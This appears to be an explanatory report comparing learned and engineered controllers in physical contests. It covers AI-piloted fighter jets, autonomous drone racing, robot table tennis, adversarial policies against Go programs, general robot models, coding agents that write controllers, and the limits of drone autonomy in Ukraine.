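Centaur fought beyond visual range, where pilots find each other with sensors and fire missiles from far away. Success there depends less on quick, accurate aim than on judging when to approach, fire and turn away. Saab (2025) says Centaur flew complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

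A crewed Gripen D was the opponent, but accounts differ on how often. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that only the third flight faced a real Gripen D and that the first two took place "via a simulator", so the real Gripen E may have fought a simulated opponent in those two. Saab also says that it changed the mission's parameters during the trials and withheld some essential data from Centaur, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. That would be a harder test than the simulated dogfights of 2020, where the agents had complete information. Neither company has published a score, so the flights show that Centaur could operate the aircraft but not whether it could beat a human pilot.

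### Flights in 2026

The X-62A's agents began to use real sensors in April 2026. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights of a test programme called HAVE HEAT, with an infrared sensor supplying the location of the target, a T-38 training jet. These flights removed the agents' most important advantage, so they are a real step beyond the 2023 dogfights. They are still weak evidence about combat, because moving into position behind a trainer is easier than outfighting a pilot who is trying to win. It is also unclear how much of the intercepting software was learned.

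In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use several such aircraft to test teams of agents beyond visual range. Its programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

In November, uncrewed jets running software from the company Shield AI flew in formation and practised beyond-visual-range tactics, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). The demonstration doesn't show how well the software would do against a capable opponent, or how much of it was learned.

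Experiments on small aircraft are easier to evaluate. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small plane flown by a policy that was trained in simulation to intercept another aircraft. Its first real flights went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the policy or the vision system was at fault. When they replaced the real target with a virtual one and gave the software its exact position, the plane could intercept it. This suggests that the vision system was the main problem, at least for that aircraft.

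*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also avoided the perception problem. Its policy trained against an evader that was also learning, then flew a real quadcopter without further training. But the evader was still simulated during these flights, and motion-capture cameras tracked the quadcopter in an arena 8 metres wide. In both experiments the learned control transferred to a real aircraft, but it did not have to find a real opponent reliably with its own sensors.

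### Has anyone tested the simulated ranking in the air?

No public test has compared a learned agent with a good rule-based one in a real aircraft. A fair test would put both in the same jet, give them the same data about the opponent, and fly them against the same pilots. The X-62A seems well suited to this, since its crew can change agents between fights on a single flight. The Air Force may already have made the comparison and kept the result secret.

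Even the learned agents' simulated ranking hasn't been confirmed in flight. A published flight score for each company's agent would show whether it held. Kohler's list of ACE's industry partners includes Lockheed Martin, which came second in 2020, EpiSci, which came seventh, and Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021. EpiSci's inclusion suggests that a low finish didn't rule a team out of the flying programme, although contracts depend on more than tournament results.

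Learned control will probably keep its advantage in close dogfights when the agent has good data about its opponent. In drone racing, RL still beat the standard controllers after moving from the simulator to a real drone, and dogfights depend on the same fast, precise flying. The advantage is less certain beyond visual range, where the outcome depends more on uncertain sensor data and the opponent's decisions. Simulators are also harder to check at that range, because data from real aircraft is scarce, expensive and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out.

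## What happens when the opponent interferes or adapts?

A drone flying alone can treat the course as fixed, but when it races a rival, its best move depends on what the rival does, and the rival may be reacting to the drone. Learned policies have raced safely among rivals after training against a wide variety of them. They have done much worse against opponents who had time to search for a weakness. Retraining has fixed particular weaknesses, but so far new ones have still turned up.

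### A small example

The same fixed policy can look strong against one opponent and weak against another. Suppose a robot plays rock, paper, scissors, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against someone who always plays scissors, the robot wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains 0.25 points a round on average. Against someone who always plays paper, it loses 0.25 points a round on average.

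A policy's *exploitability* is the most an opponent who knows the policy can gain against it on average, which here is 0.25 a round. A robot that plays each move with probability one third has an exploitability of zero. But it gains nothing on average against the person who always plays scissors, so the safest policy isn't the best one against a weak opponent.

Self-play doesn't automatically find the safe mixture. A robot that trains against a copy of itself playing rock will learn to play paper. Against that version it learns scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the third loses to the first. A common remedy is *fictitious self-play*, which keeps the old versions and trains against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the average play across all versions then approaches one third for each move. But a drone race has far more than three possible moves, and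 the robot trains only against the opponents that self-play happens to produce.

### Several drones on one track

The Delft team's drone was the fastest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, but it came third in the four-drone autonomous race. Bahnam and colleagues explain that it took off first and then had to lap the others. It could not detect them and flew into one. The Technology Innovation Institute's team, TII Racing, won that race, according to Drone Champions League.

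In January 2026 the Delft team won the gold race, the multi-drone event for the top group. The organisers' press release, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, credits the team with "strong multi-agent planning", but there appears to be no public account of what it changed in its software. Speed can't explain the win, because TII Racing was faster in the time trial, at 12.032 seconds against Delft's 12.832, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026).

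Changes to the competition probably also helped. The organisers had strengthened the standard drone and wanted teams to perform consistently over several sessions, according to Inc. Arabia's *From Breakthrough To Competition*. They also grouped the teams by speed. The silver race was for the teams ranked fourth to sixth, so the gold race was presumably for the top three. In a two-lap race, a drone can lap another only if it is at least twice as fast. Delft's drone was more than twice as fast as the slowest ones in 2025. At the speeds of the 2026 time trial, TII's drone would have needed about 16 laps to lap Delft's. A collision like the one that made Delft lose the 2025 race was therefore much less likely, whether or not its drone could now detect its rivals.

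A team could also win without avoiding other drones. FlyBy, a student team from TU Wien, won the silver race with software that detected gates but apparently not other drones, according to the team's own account, *A2RL Season2* (Klimont, 2026). It took 15 of a possible 25 points in the first five races. In one of them, a collision knocked out another drone, but FlyBy's flew on with its position estimate intact.

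FlyBy had switched from model predictive control (MPC) to reinforcement learning (RL) only days before. Its best lap was 9.4 seconds with MPC, after months of work, and 7.8 seconds with RL. Both of its silver-race rivals used MPC. One of them, KAIST, had flown faster laps than FlyBy but kept crashing. CVAR-UPM's *Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League* reports that the other came second with a form of contouring control. Comparing FlyBy's own lap times is more useful because the drone was the same, although the team stopped improving its MPC after switching.

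Real avoidance would be harder with these drones, since each has a single forward-facing camera and can't see a rival behind it. *AI drones face off elite pilots as $600,000 A2RL championship returns* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes Stéphane Timpano, who runs the organising company, as saying that the teams all know where the gates are and that "the challenge starts when another drone enters the picture."

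### Practising against a league

The best evidence on training for crowded races comes from *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind. They point out that Swift's races against champions had hardly tested interaction. In the races Swift won, it led from start to finish, so it was almost flying alone after the first few seconds.

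Their new policy receives the relative position and velocity of every other drone. It trained in simulation, in this order:

1. At first the other drones were invisible and the learner could fly through them, so it could learn to race.
2. Then they became visible and solid. The simulator also added a rough model of *downwash*, the air that a drone's rotors push down onto anything below.
3. Three-quarters of the time, the opponents were earlier versions of the learner. The newest of about 55 saved versions was roughly 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest.
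4. Otherwise, they came from a fixed pool of 20 other policies. Four of these had trained alone and ignored everyone else. The other sixteen came from a group of four drones that had trained together.

The whole process took about 27 hours on one graphics card. The researchers compared it with simpler training methods over 64,000 simulated races, each with four drones drawn from a mixture of all the methods:

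| Practice opponents | Average lap | Reliability in simulated four-drone races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races |
| The same three partners throughout | 5.02 s | Better, but poor against unfamiliar rivals |
| Its own earlier versions | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the race |
| Earlier versions and the fixed pool | 4.96 s | Highest completion of all |

The second row is a physical version of the rock, paper, scissors problem. Four drones that had trained together almost never collided, because each had settled on its own line around the track. But when one of these policies raced against copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60%, because it had learned to avoid its three partners rather than drones in general.

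Training against varied opponents had limits too. The league-trained policy had never raced more than three rivals, and its completion rate fell to 56% with eight drones on the track. Policies that had trained alone crashed far more often than it did, but they took the largest share of first places because they flew at full speed and sometimes finished anyway. A team might reasonably choose one of these reckless policies if it only cares about winning a single race, but not if it is collecting points over several races.

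On the real Split-S track, the league-trained drones raced Marvin Schaepper, one of the three pilots who had faced Swift. He won none of the nine races. In five one-against-one races, the drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races against three drones at once, the drones completed 92% of the distance on average and he completed 58%. Geles and colleagues attribute his crashes to the risks he took to catch up, which is plausible because he finished all ten solo flights without crashing.

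The paper's title calls this superhuman, but the contest was lopsided. Motion-capture cameras gave the drones the position and speed of everything on the track, including Schaepper's drone, while he had only the video from his own. He was also the only human pilot, and there were only nine races. The league-trained policy was compared with other training methods only in simulation, so the real races show that it works, but not how much league training helped.

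### Learned blocking and overtaking

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* describes drones trained only to win. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate ahead of its rival, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing the lap first, with small penalties for crashes and violent turns. It earned nothing for getting closer to a gate. Drones trained with the usual reward, which is based on progress toward the next gate, did well on open tracks but failed completely when obstacles forced them to fly away from a gate before reaching it.

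The policy learned some race tactics from this reward without being taught them. In one real race, the leading drone protected a narrow lead by swinging wide as it entered a gate, which pushed its rival into the frame. The policy also slowed down after an opponent crashed, which Swift could not do. On the harder of two tracks, the policy's top speed was 9.9 metres per second while its opponent was still flying and 8.7 after the opponent crashed.

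In races between the same drones, one policy beat strong rivals but struggled against a weak one. On the simpler real track, it outperformed a drone trained on gate progress. But it won none of its three races against a drone trained with an extra reward for overtaking, which lost to every other opponent. The weak drone flew so oddly that the better one crashed every time, twice when it was clearly ahead. Three races is very few, but the results were similar in simulation, where the policy won all 50 races against the gate-progress drone on that track and only 66% against the weak one.

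Work on learned overtaking and blocking in cars is still mostly simulated. Gran Turismo Sophy learned to pass champions, but in a video game. Two more recent projects, also in simulation only, look at how a car should treat a rival:

- **Blocking.** Xi, Liao and Ersal (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, built a hybrid. A learned policy chooses where on the track the car should place itself to get in the way of a faster car behind, and MPC steers towards those points without exceeding the tyres' grip. The faster car needed 14.6 seconds on average to get past, up from 8.8 when the blocking part was missing. The comparison car made no attempt to defend, so a hand-written blocking rule might do as well.
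- **Unfamiliar rivals.** Moustafa and Dusparic (2025), in *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, trained cars against rivals whose speed and steering varied by a small amount, then tested them against a range twice as wide. Of the 49 driving styles in the test, 40 lay outside the training range. Cars that received two numbers describing the rival's style coped better and drove more safely than cars that did not. In a real race, a car would have to work out those numbers for itself. These rivals also drove far below their normal speed and didn't change their style during a race, so the test covers unfamiliar opponents but not adaptive ones.

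### Table tennis against people who adapt

Table tennis is a better test of adaptation than drone racing. A player can try something new on every point and lose only that point if it fails, while a failed experiment in a race can wreck the drone.

In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues at Google DeepMind matched a robot arm against 29 people who had never faced it. They modified the rules because the robot couldn't serve. The robot won 13 of the 29 matches. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, and lost to every advanced player.

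The robot had a set of trained skills, such as a forehand with topspin, and a separate controller that chose among them. During a match, the controller tracked which skills worked against that opponent and used them more. So the robot adapted too, but only by changing how it chose among the strokes it already had. Its main weakness was backspin. A ball with heavy backspin stays low, and the robot had trouble reading the spin and getting its bat under the ball without hitting the table. Good players noticed this and played more backspin, and switching strokes was little help when none of the robot's strokes could return the ball.

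Sony AI's robot Ace has since reached a much higher level. In results published in *Nature* in 2026, it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both its matches against professionals. Sony AI has also reported later wins over professionals. These players were much better able to find a weakness than the beginners who played DeepMind's robot, so the results suggest that a robot can have few weaknesses that a person can find within one match. We can't tell from them how Ace would do against someone who had practised against it for a month.

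### Opponents trained to find a weakness

A learned policy can fail against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues froze the policies of simulated humanoids that had learned by self-play, then trained new opponents solely to beat them. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. The ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time, but the adversarial one raised that to 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the floor in strange positions, unlike anything in the runner's training, and the runner fell over.

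The attacker won by manipulating what the runner saw. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did far better against the attacker, even though it had less information. Retraining the runner against this attacker also helped, but the researchers could then train a new attacker that beat it in a different way.

Much stronger agents can have such holes too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save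 the ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences for KataGo: training it on positions that contained the trap, training it over many rounds against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different type. Some defended versions could handle the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. Go has exact rules, perfect information and almost unlimited practice games, so it should be easier to build a robust agent for Go than for a robot arena.

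This kind of attack is harder to carry out on a physical robot. The attackers played huge numbers of games against a frozen copy of their victim, whereas Minchan Kim had nine heats to figure out the drone he beat 5–4. Physics also limits what an attacker can do, and a fighting robot that lies down in a strange position may get hit. But the attacker needs the practice only once. If a person can learn the winning trick, as with Go, anybody can use it.

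### Are engineered controllers any harder to exploit?

An engineered controller is also a fixed policy, so the rock, paper, scissors argument applies to it. TUM's 2024 racing car hit a rival that braked earlier than TUM's software had predicted, and a rival who knew the prediction rule could brake early on purpose. A sumo robot that always charges at whatever its sensor detects is even easier to exploit, because an opponent can lure it.

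The main advantage of an engineered controller is that people can read it. Once TUM's engineers know that the car misjudges early braking, they can change the prediction or leave a bigger gap, and they can be fairly sure what else the change will affect. KataGo's developers retrained it against one trap, but they couldn't be as sure about the next. Readable code also helps an attacker who gets hold of it.

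How much a controller reacts to its opponent may matter more than whether it was learned. MonoRace's policy did not observe other drones, so a rival could not mislead it by flying oddly. The same was true of the runner that couldn't see the blocker. The drone that crashed against a weak opponent, however, did observe that opponent. But a controller that ignores its opponent is easy to block or hit, so this is a good defence only when contact is rare.

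Nobody appears to have directly compared an RL policy with an MPC controller when both respond to rivals. A fair test would give an attacker the same amount of simulated practice against each and measure how far the controllers' win rates fall. MPC would probably handle unusual behaviour better, because it calculates distances to a rival in the same way wherever the rival is. It might do worse against deliberate blocking, because a rival can learn to exploit its simple predictions.

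Shared software could make the problem more pressing in some leagues. Many of the humanoid soccer teams at RoboCup 2026 used the walking policy that Booster supplied with its robots. Any team that owns one of those robots can practise against that policy for as long as it likes, and a trick that knocks one robot using the policy off balance would probably work on the others.

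## Has a general-purpose model won a physical contest?

A general robot model has probably won a contest of household and shop work, but none appears to have won a race, a match or a fight against systems built for that event. In August 2026 the Chinese company Galbot won three events at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, reportedly with a single model. Most of its rivals were people operating robots by remote control.

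A win counts here only if one system trained for many tasks beat systems built for the contest, on a physical machine, against a rival or a clock. The Delft drone doesn't qualify because it could only race.

### Three gold medals in Beijing

In the household event, each robot had about 30 minutes to tidy several rooms and to wash, fold and hang up clothes. Partway through, a voice announced a parcel at the door, and the robot had to fetch it and then resume where it had stopped. In the catering event, robots picked up food with tongs, heated it in a microwave and served it with a drink. In the supermarket event, robots had 20 minutes to fill orders, restock shelves and put back misplaced products.

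*全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (张, 2026) reports that Galbot had the highest score and the shortest time of the 16 teams in the household event, finished the catering tasks in 6 minutes and 55 seconds, and took all three supermarket medals. Galbot's robots did all this without remote control, using a model called AstraBrain.

The organisers halved the scores of teleoperated teams, a rule that Daily News also reports, but most teams still chose remote control. One competitor explained in *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*, an article on the technology site Leiphone, that losing half the marks was better than having the robot freeze or wreck the kitchen.

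Under that rule, once Galbot had more than half the available points, a teleoperated team couldn't overtake it even with a perfect run. Galbot scored 305 points in the household event, close to the maximum. It also had the shortest time in that event, which is better evidence because the rule didn't affect times, but controlling a robot's hands remotely is slow. Galbot mostly beat teleoperated robots, and it is unclear whether any rival was an engineered specialist.

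It is also unclear how general the winner was. Both Chinese articles read like company publicity. Leiphone claims that the model needed no special tuning for the Games, but neither article gives evidence for this or says whether the same trained network ran in all three events. Galbot's robots already operate at about 200 retail sites, so picking and restocking products was routine for them.

### Contests between general models

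Other contests have compared general models with each other. At a June 2026 workshop contest, every team had to use one model for 30 tasks on real robots. Xiaomi's model won with a success rate of 40.89%, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Team Wins Double Champion* (2026). It was the only entry above 40%, so even the winner failed about three times in five. Xiaomi also won a supermarket contest in which robots fetched drinks on spoken request, with a success rate of 94%, probably in large part because the tasks were much narrower.

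That same month, the start-up Spirit AI reached the top of RoboArena, a public ranking of general models, according to *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026). RoboArena relies on volunteers who compare two policies at a time. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* (itcanthink) reports that volunteers often left their assigned comparisons unfinished and that Spirit's position rested on a small sample.

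None of these contests had an opponent who could interfere with the robot. A Galbot humanoid played tennis at the Games, but a photo caption in Prothom Alo describes the match as a demonstration. Table tennis robots have beaten skilled players, but those robots were trained specifically for table tennis, so they are learned specialists.

### How a general robot model works

Most general robot models are *vision-language-action models*. Their builders usually start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. To use it:

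1. The robot sends the model its camera images, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "put the cup on the coaster".
2. The large network turns these into an internal summary of the scene and the task.
3. A part of the model trained on robot movements turns the summary into the next action, or a short batch of actions.
4. Conventional controllers in the arm carry out the actions, and the cycle starts again with new images.

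Galbot's AstraBrain and Xiaomi's winning entry are *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

The pre-trained network gives the model its breadth, because it was trained on examples of many kinds of cups and coasters before controlling a robot. But its size makes it slow. A model with five billion parameters, about the size of π0.7, takes up 10 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the computer has to read nearly all of them for each decision. An onboard computer that reads 200 gigabytes a second needs at least 50 milliseconds to do this, so it can make at most 20 decisions a second. The Delft drone's 10,000 parameters would take up 20 kilobytes at the same two bytes each.

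Builders save time by running the large network less often than the part that produces actions. *AR-VLA* (2026) tested a real robot arm in a common research setup with five actions a second, and updated the large network once every four actions, or every 0.8 seconds. The Delft drone sent its motors 500 commands a second, a hundred times as many. At its top speed of 28 metres per second, it moved less than 6 centimetres between commands. With the robot arm's timing, it would have moved 5.6 metres between commands and 22 metres between updates of the large network.

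Some general models act much faster than this by planning longer batches of actions. But a robot in the middle of a batch is still acting on what it saw before the batch began, which matters far more when an opponent is charging at it than when it is folding a shirt. A general model could instead choose the tactics and leave the fast movements to a small trained policy, although the result would then depend partly on a specialist.

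### General models against single-task policies

Laboratories have compared general policies with single-task policies more carefully than any contest has. *DM0* (2026) tested two versions of the same two-billion-parameter model on real robots, one trained on every task and the other specialised. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trained a separate policy for each of ten objects, then used those policies' successful attempts to train one policy for all ten. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared π0.5, an earlier relative of π0.7, with ACT, a much smaller model that learns from demonstrations of a task.

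| Test | General policy | Specialised policy |
|---|---|---|
| *DM0*, several real robots | 37.3% | 62.0% |
| *UniDex-ViTac*, ten objects | 68.3% | 94.3% |
| *Colosseum V2*, one arm | 21.2% | 29.2% |
| *Colosseum V2*, two arms | 12.6% | 44.5% |

The specialists won every comparison, but two of the three were uneven. In *UniDex-ViTac*, the specialists received exact information about the object that a real robot's sensors couldn't supply. In *Colosseum V2*, π0.5 may have had too little training data for its size, and it coped better than ACT when the scene changed. The *DM0* result is the most convincing because both versions came from the same model. The general version failed most attempts overall, but always succeeded at stacking coloured blocks and putting a cup on a coaster.

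*DM0*'s specialist is a general model with extra training, and some contest teams build their specialists the same way. Team UTokyo's *RSS 2026 Post-Training pi0.5 Models* lists a multi-task version of π0.5 for one 2026 challenge, alongside separate versions for inserting a mouse battery, playing Tower of Hanoi and sealing a bottle. When a specialist beats a general model, much of its skill may therefore come from general training.

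*Qwen-VLA* (2026) is a counterexample in simulation. It reports that a single model beat most rivals that had each been tuned for one benchmark, scoring 73.7% on a simulated arm against 64.6% for one of them. But each benchmark contains several tasks, so these rivals were broader than the single-task policies in the table. None of the four papers' comparisons involved an opponent.

### Language models that build the controller

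A general model could also win a contest by building the robot's controller beforehand instead of controlling the robot itself. For example, a language model could write the robot's program or train a small policy, and the finished controller could then run as fast as any other specialist.

Early systems of this kind used language models to write reward functions. Eureka (2023) had a language model write one as code, trained a policy with it in simulation, then gave the model the results and prompted it for a better version. DrEureka (2024) also used the language model to choose the ranges for domain randomisation. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) points out that writing rewards automates only one step of training a policy. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes newer agents that also revise the training code and organise the experiments.

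In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no expertise in robotics split into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Anthropic's model Claude. Ilie, Freeman and Troy's *Project Fetch* (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 averaged under 10 minutes, compared with 181 for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

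The model still couldn't fetch the ball reliably. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but didn't correct well when the ball rolled off course. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program this. The dog's own software handled the walking, so the experiment tested how well a model could use a finished robot.

The next experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, split the job of finding and following a person in an office with a drone into five parts. It compared 15 models with software that people had written with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the software at least once on four of the five parts, and on average on three. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the software did, but its map of the office was so poor that it flew towards a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The drone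 flew slowly in a single office, so the tests were very different from a race.

Language models can also operate a robot directly by calling ready-made functions for seeing and moving. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark for general models with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, succeeded 64.9% of the time in simulation, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The platform still supplied the fast control of the arm.

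### Can an AI agent write a controller as good as a trained one?

Wei and colleagues tested this in simulation. Three Claude models each had an hour per attempt to write a controller in a single Python file, without neural networks. The researchers then compared these controllers with RL policies for the same simulated machines. These were the results for a humanoid, from nine attempts at each task:

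| Task | Agents' attempts that passed | RL policies |
|---|---|---|
| Run fast and earn at least 90% of the RL policy's reward | 3 of 9 | Too slow |
| Walk despite changes such as weaker motors | 6 of 9 | Passed with domain randomisation |
| Walk briskly, earn a high reward and cope with changes | 2 of 9 | Passed without domain randomisation, failed with it |
| Walk despite pushes of 100 newtons | 0 of 9 | Passed with domain randomisation |

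The third row looks better for the agents than it is. The researchers included only changes that the ordinary RL policy could already handle, so that policy was bound to pass. Each RL policy also came from a single training run, and a specialist team might have trained a better one. Still, in an hour an agent sometimes produced a controller that ran faster and earned a higher reward than the trained policy. All three fast controllers failed when the motors were weaker. The agents did worst in the last row, which is the closest to a contest with physical contact.

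In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents trained policies on real robot arms. People first helped the agents set up safety limits, an automatic check for success and a way to reset the scene. The agents then chose training methods, rewrote the code and tested the results without further help. Their policies reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a cable tie. Learning to insert pins took more than an hour and a half with one robot, but about 40 minutes with eight robots and eight agents sharing their results.

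The robot could retry up to eight times, which makes a 99% success rate easier to reach. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of them would finish the task within eight attempts 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues count recovery from a failed attempt as part of the skill, which is reasonable for a robot at a workbench, but a racing drone that hits a gate usually gets no second attempt. The work was also harder in the physical world. All three coding agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed at the real version.

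Agents have begun to design robot bodies as well. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), four coding agents designed all the robots, which the researchers then built and tested. This could eventually matter in robot combat, where results depend heavily on the machine's shape.

There appears to be no record of a contest entry built mainly by AI agents. The AI Grand Prix may have had one, since its rules allow generative AI. Brejlová describes a human programmer on the Czech team but doesn't say how much of the code came from AI. An agent that trains a policy to fly the drone seems more likely to win a race than a general model that flies it directly, since the policy can be as small and fast as Delft's.

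### Does general learning win in the end?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a system helps at first, but that general methods using more computation to search or learn eventually overtake the hand-built systems. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) lists chess, Go and computer vision among Sutton's examples.

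The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that learning changes where human design is needed but doesn't remove it. Image-recognition networks, for example, work partly because people designed their structure to detect an object anywhere in a picture. People also choose the training method and label the data. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out, and wanted to count the total cost of a system, including electricity. Self-driving cars of the time used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain.

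Drone racing only partly supports Sutton's view. Song and colleagues' RL policy won without a planned trajectory, so having less built-in knowledge helped it. But people wrote its reward and simulator, and ten minutes of training is not a massive amount of computation. Delft's drone, with its engineered vision and position tracking, fits Brooks's view better.

The specialists' lead over general models doesn't refute Sutton, because his argument is about the long run. That also makes the argument hard to test, since a supporter can call any specialist's lead temporary. The speed of improvement is more informative. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to the robot dog by itself, and by June 2026 Opus 4.7 was far faster than either human team. Ilie and colleagues say this came from general scaling, without a concerted effort to improve the models' robotics skills, which is the kind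 of progress to expect if Sutton is right.

The newest systems also support Brooks's reply. *SimEX* (2026) notes that when a language model writes a robot's program in one go, success often depends on functions that people have supplied for perception, planning and grasping. People helped to set up *ENPIRE*'s experiments. In *ControlHarbor*, the agents' fast humanoid controllers all reused textbook methods that people had devised. One was SIMBICON (2007), which cycles through a few target poses and keeps the robot balanced by adjusting where each foot lands.

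A design like SIMBICON now takes very little work to reuse. People had to invent it only once, and an agent can adapt it to a new machine within an hour. *ENPIRE*'s agents wrote their own tests for success after seeing a few minutes of examples, which is design work that Brooks would have expected people to do. Human design has shifted again, this time into what the general model has already learned, and each new robot seems to need less new design work. Brooks's objection about computation still holds for large models that have to run on small machines. A general model that trains a small policy avoids that problem during the contest, though not during training.

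A fair test would give a team of experts and a coding agent the same drone, simulator and deadline, and record each entry's lap time and the hours of human work behind it. If the agent's drone won with only a few hours of human help, that would be strong evidence for Sutton's view. If it won only after people had supplied the state estimation, the reward and a tested simulator, Brooks could fairly say that the human work had shifted to those parts rather than disappeared.

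## How much carries over from the arena to the battlefield?

A racing drone's speed and precision could be useful in war, but the drone depends on help it would not have on a battlefield. In Ukraine, software often guides the last part of a drone attack, but a person normally still picks the target. Cheap drones with little autonomy do most of the damage.

### What the arena supplies

In August 2026 SPRIND, a German federal innovation agency, held a contest at Erding Air Base that removed much of this help. SPRIND's *Decisions from the Air* (2026) describes drones that flew with no pilot and no satellite navigation. Each received a task before take-off, such as leaving a package "in front of the red bicycle" at a certain house or finding a person in a blue shirt in a wooded area. Contests usually supply six things that the world does not:

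1. Known gates or markings. The Delft drone needed them to work out its position. SPRIND's drones had to recognise ordinary objects from a description, so slow drones can now do without gates. There appears to be no public example of a drone flying at champion speed without them.
2. A fixed map. As the AI Grand Prix semi-final showed, a drone can manage without a map, but so far it seems to lose most of its speed.
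3. A bounded area. SPRIND's final still took place inside an air base. Driverless taxis work among the public, but only in areas that their operators have chosen and prepared.
4. A referee. Officials define success and can stop a run that becomes dangerous. An armed machine acting alone would have to judge whether a person was a soldier or a civilian, and none of these contests tested that.
5. Repairs between runs. A drone built to destroy itself in an attack doesn't need any, so cheap production can replace the repair crew. It does have to work the first time. SPRIND's teams had 14 months to prepare and still found it hard to get everything working on the day.
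6. Rivals who obey rules. The winning drone, from the University of Klagenfurt, kept following a person who hid, set off smoke flares and opened an umbrella. That is impressive, but an army has months to look for a weakness. The Strategist, published by an Australian research institute, describes a constant race in Ukraine in which each side counters the other's new tactics.

Recent work has made the most progress on finding the way and the least on judging people and coping with a determined enemy.

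### What software does in Ukraine and what people still decide

Reports from Ukraine are easy to misread because the country's military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, noted this and found that AI helped with separate jobs such as navigation, but that no system ran a whole mission by itself.

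This was still broadly true in June 2026, when CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* described target recognition and navigation aids as routine. Most small attack drones are *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera, as in drone racing. A typical FPV strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

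A growing number of these drones can fly the last stretch on their own once a person has picked the target. According to *Engines of war*, CSIS estimates that such guidance can raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, a unit needs almost seven manually flown drones for each hit, but only about 1.3 guided ones. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and the guided drones may have had easier targets or better crews.

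CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is less clear about Russia. It says nobody has fielded a drone that handles everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, yet it calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous". Perhaps the V2U can find and attack a target alone but can't plan a whole mission. Russia is likely to keep improving such drones, because it tests AI tools in combat and then expands the use of those that work, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

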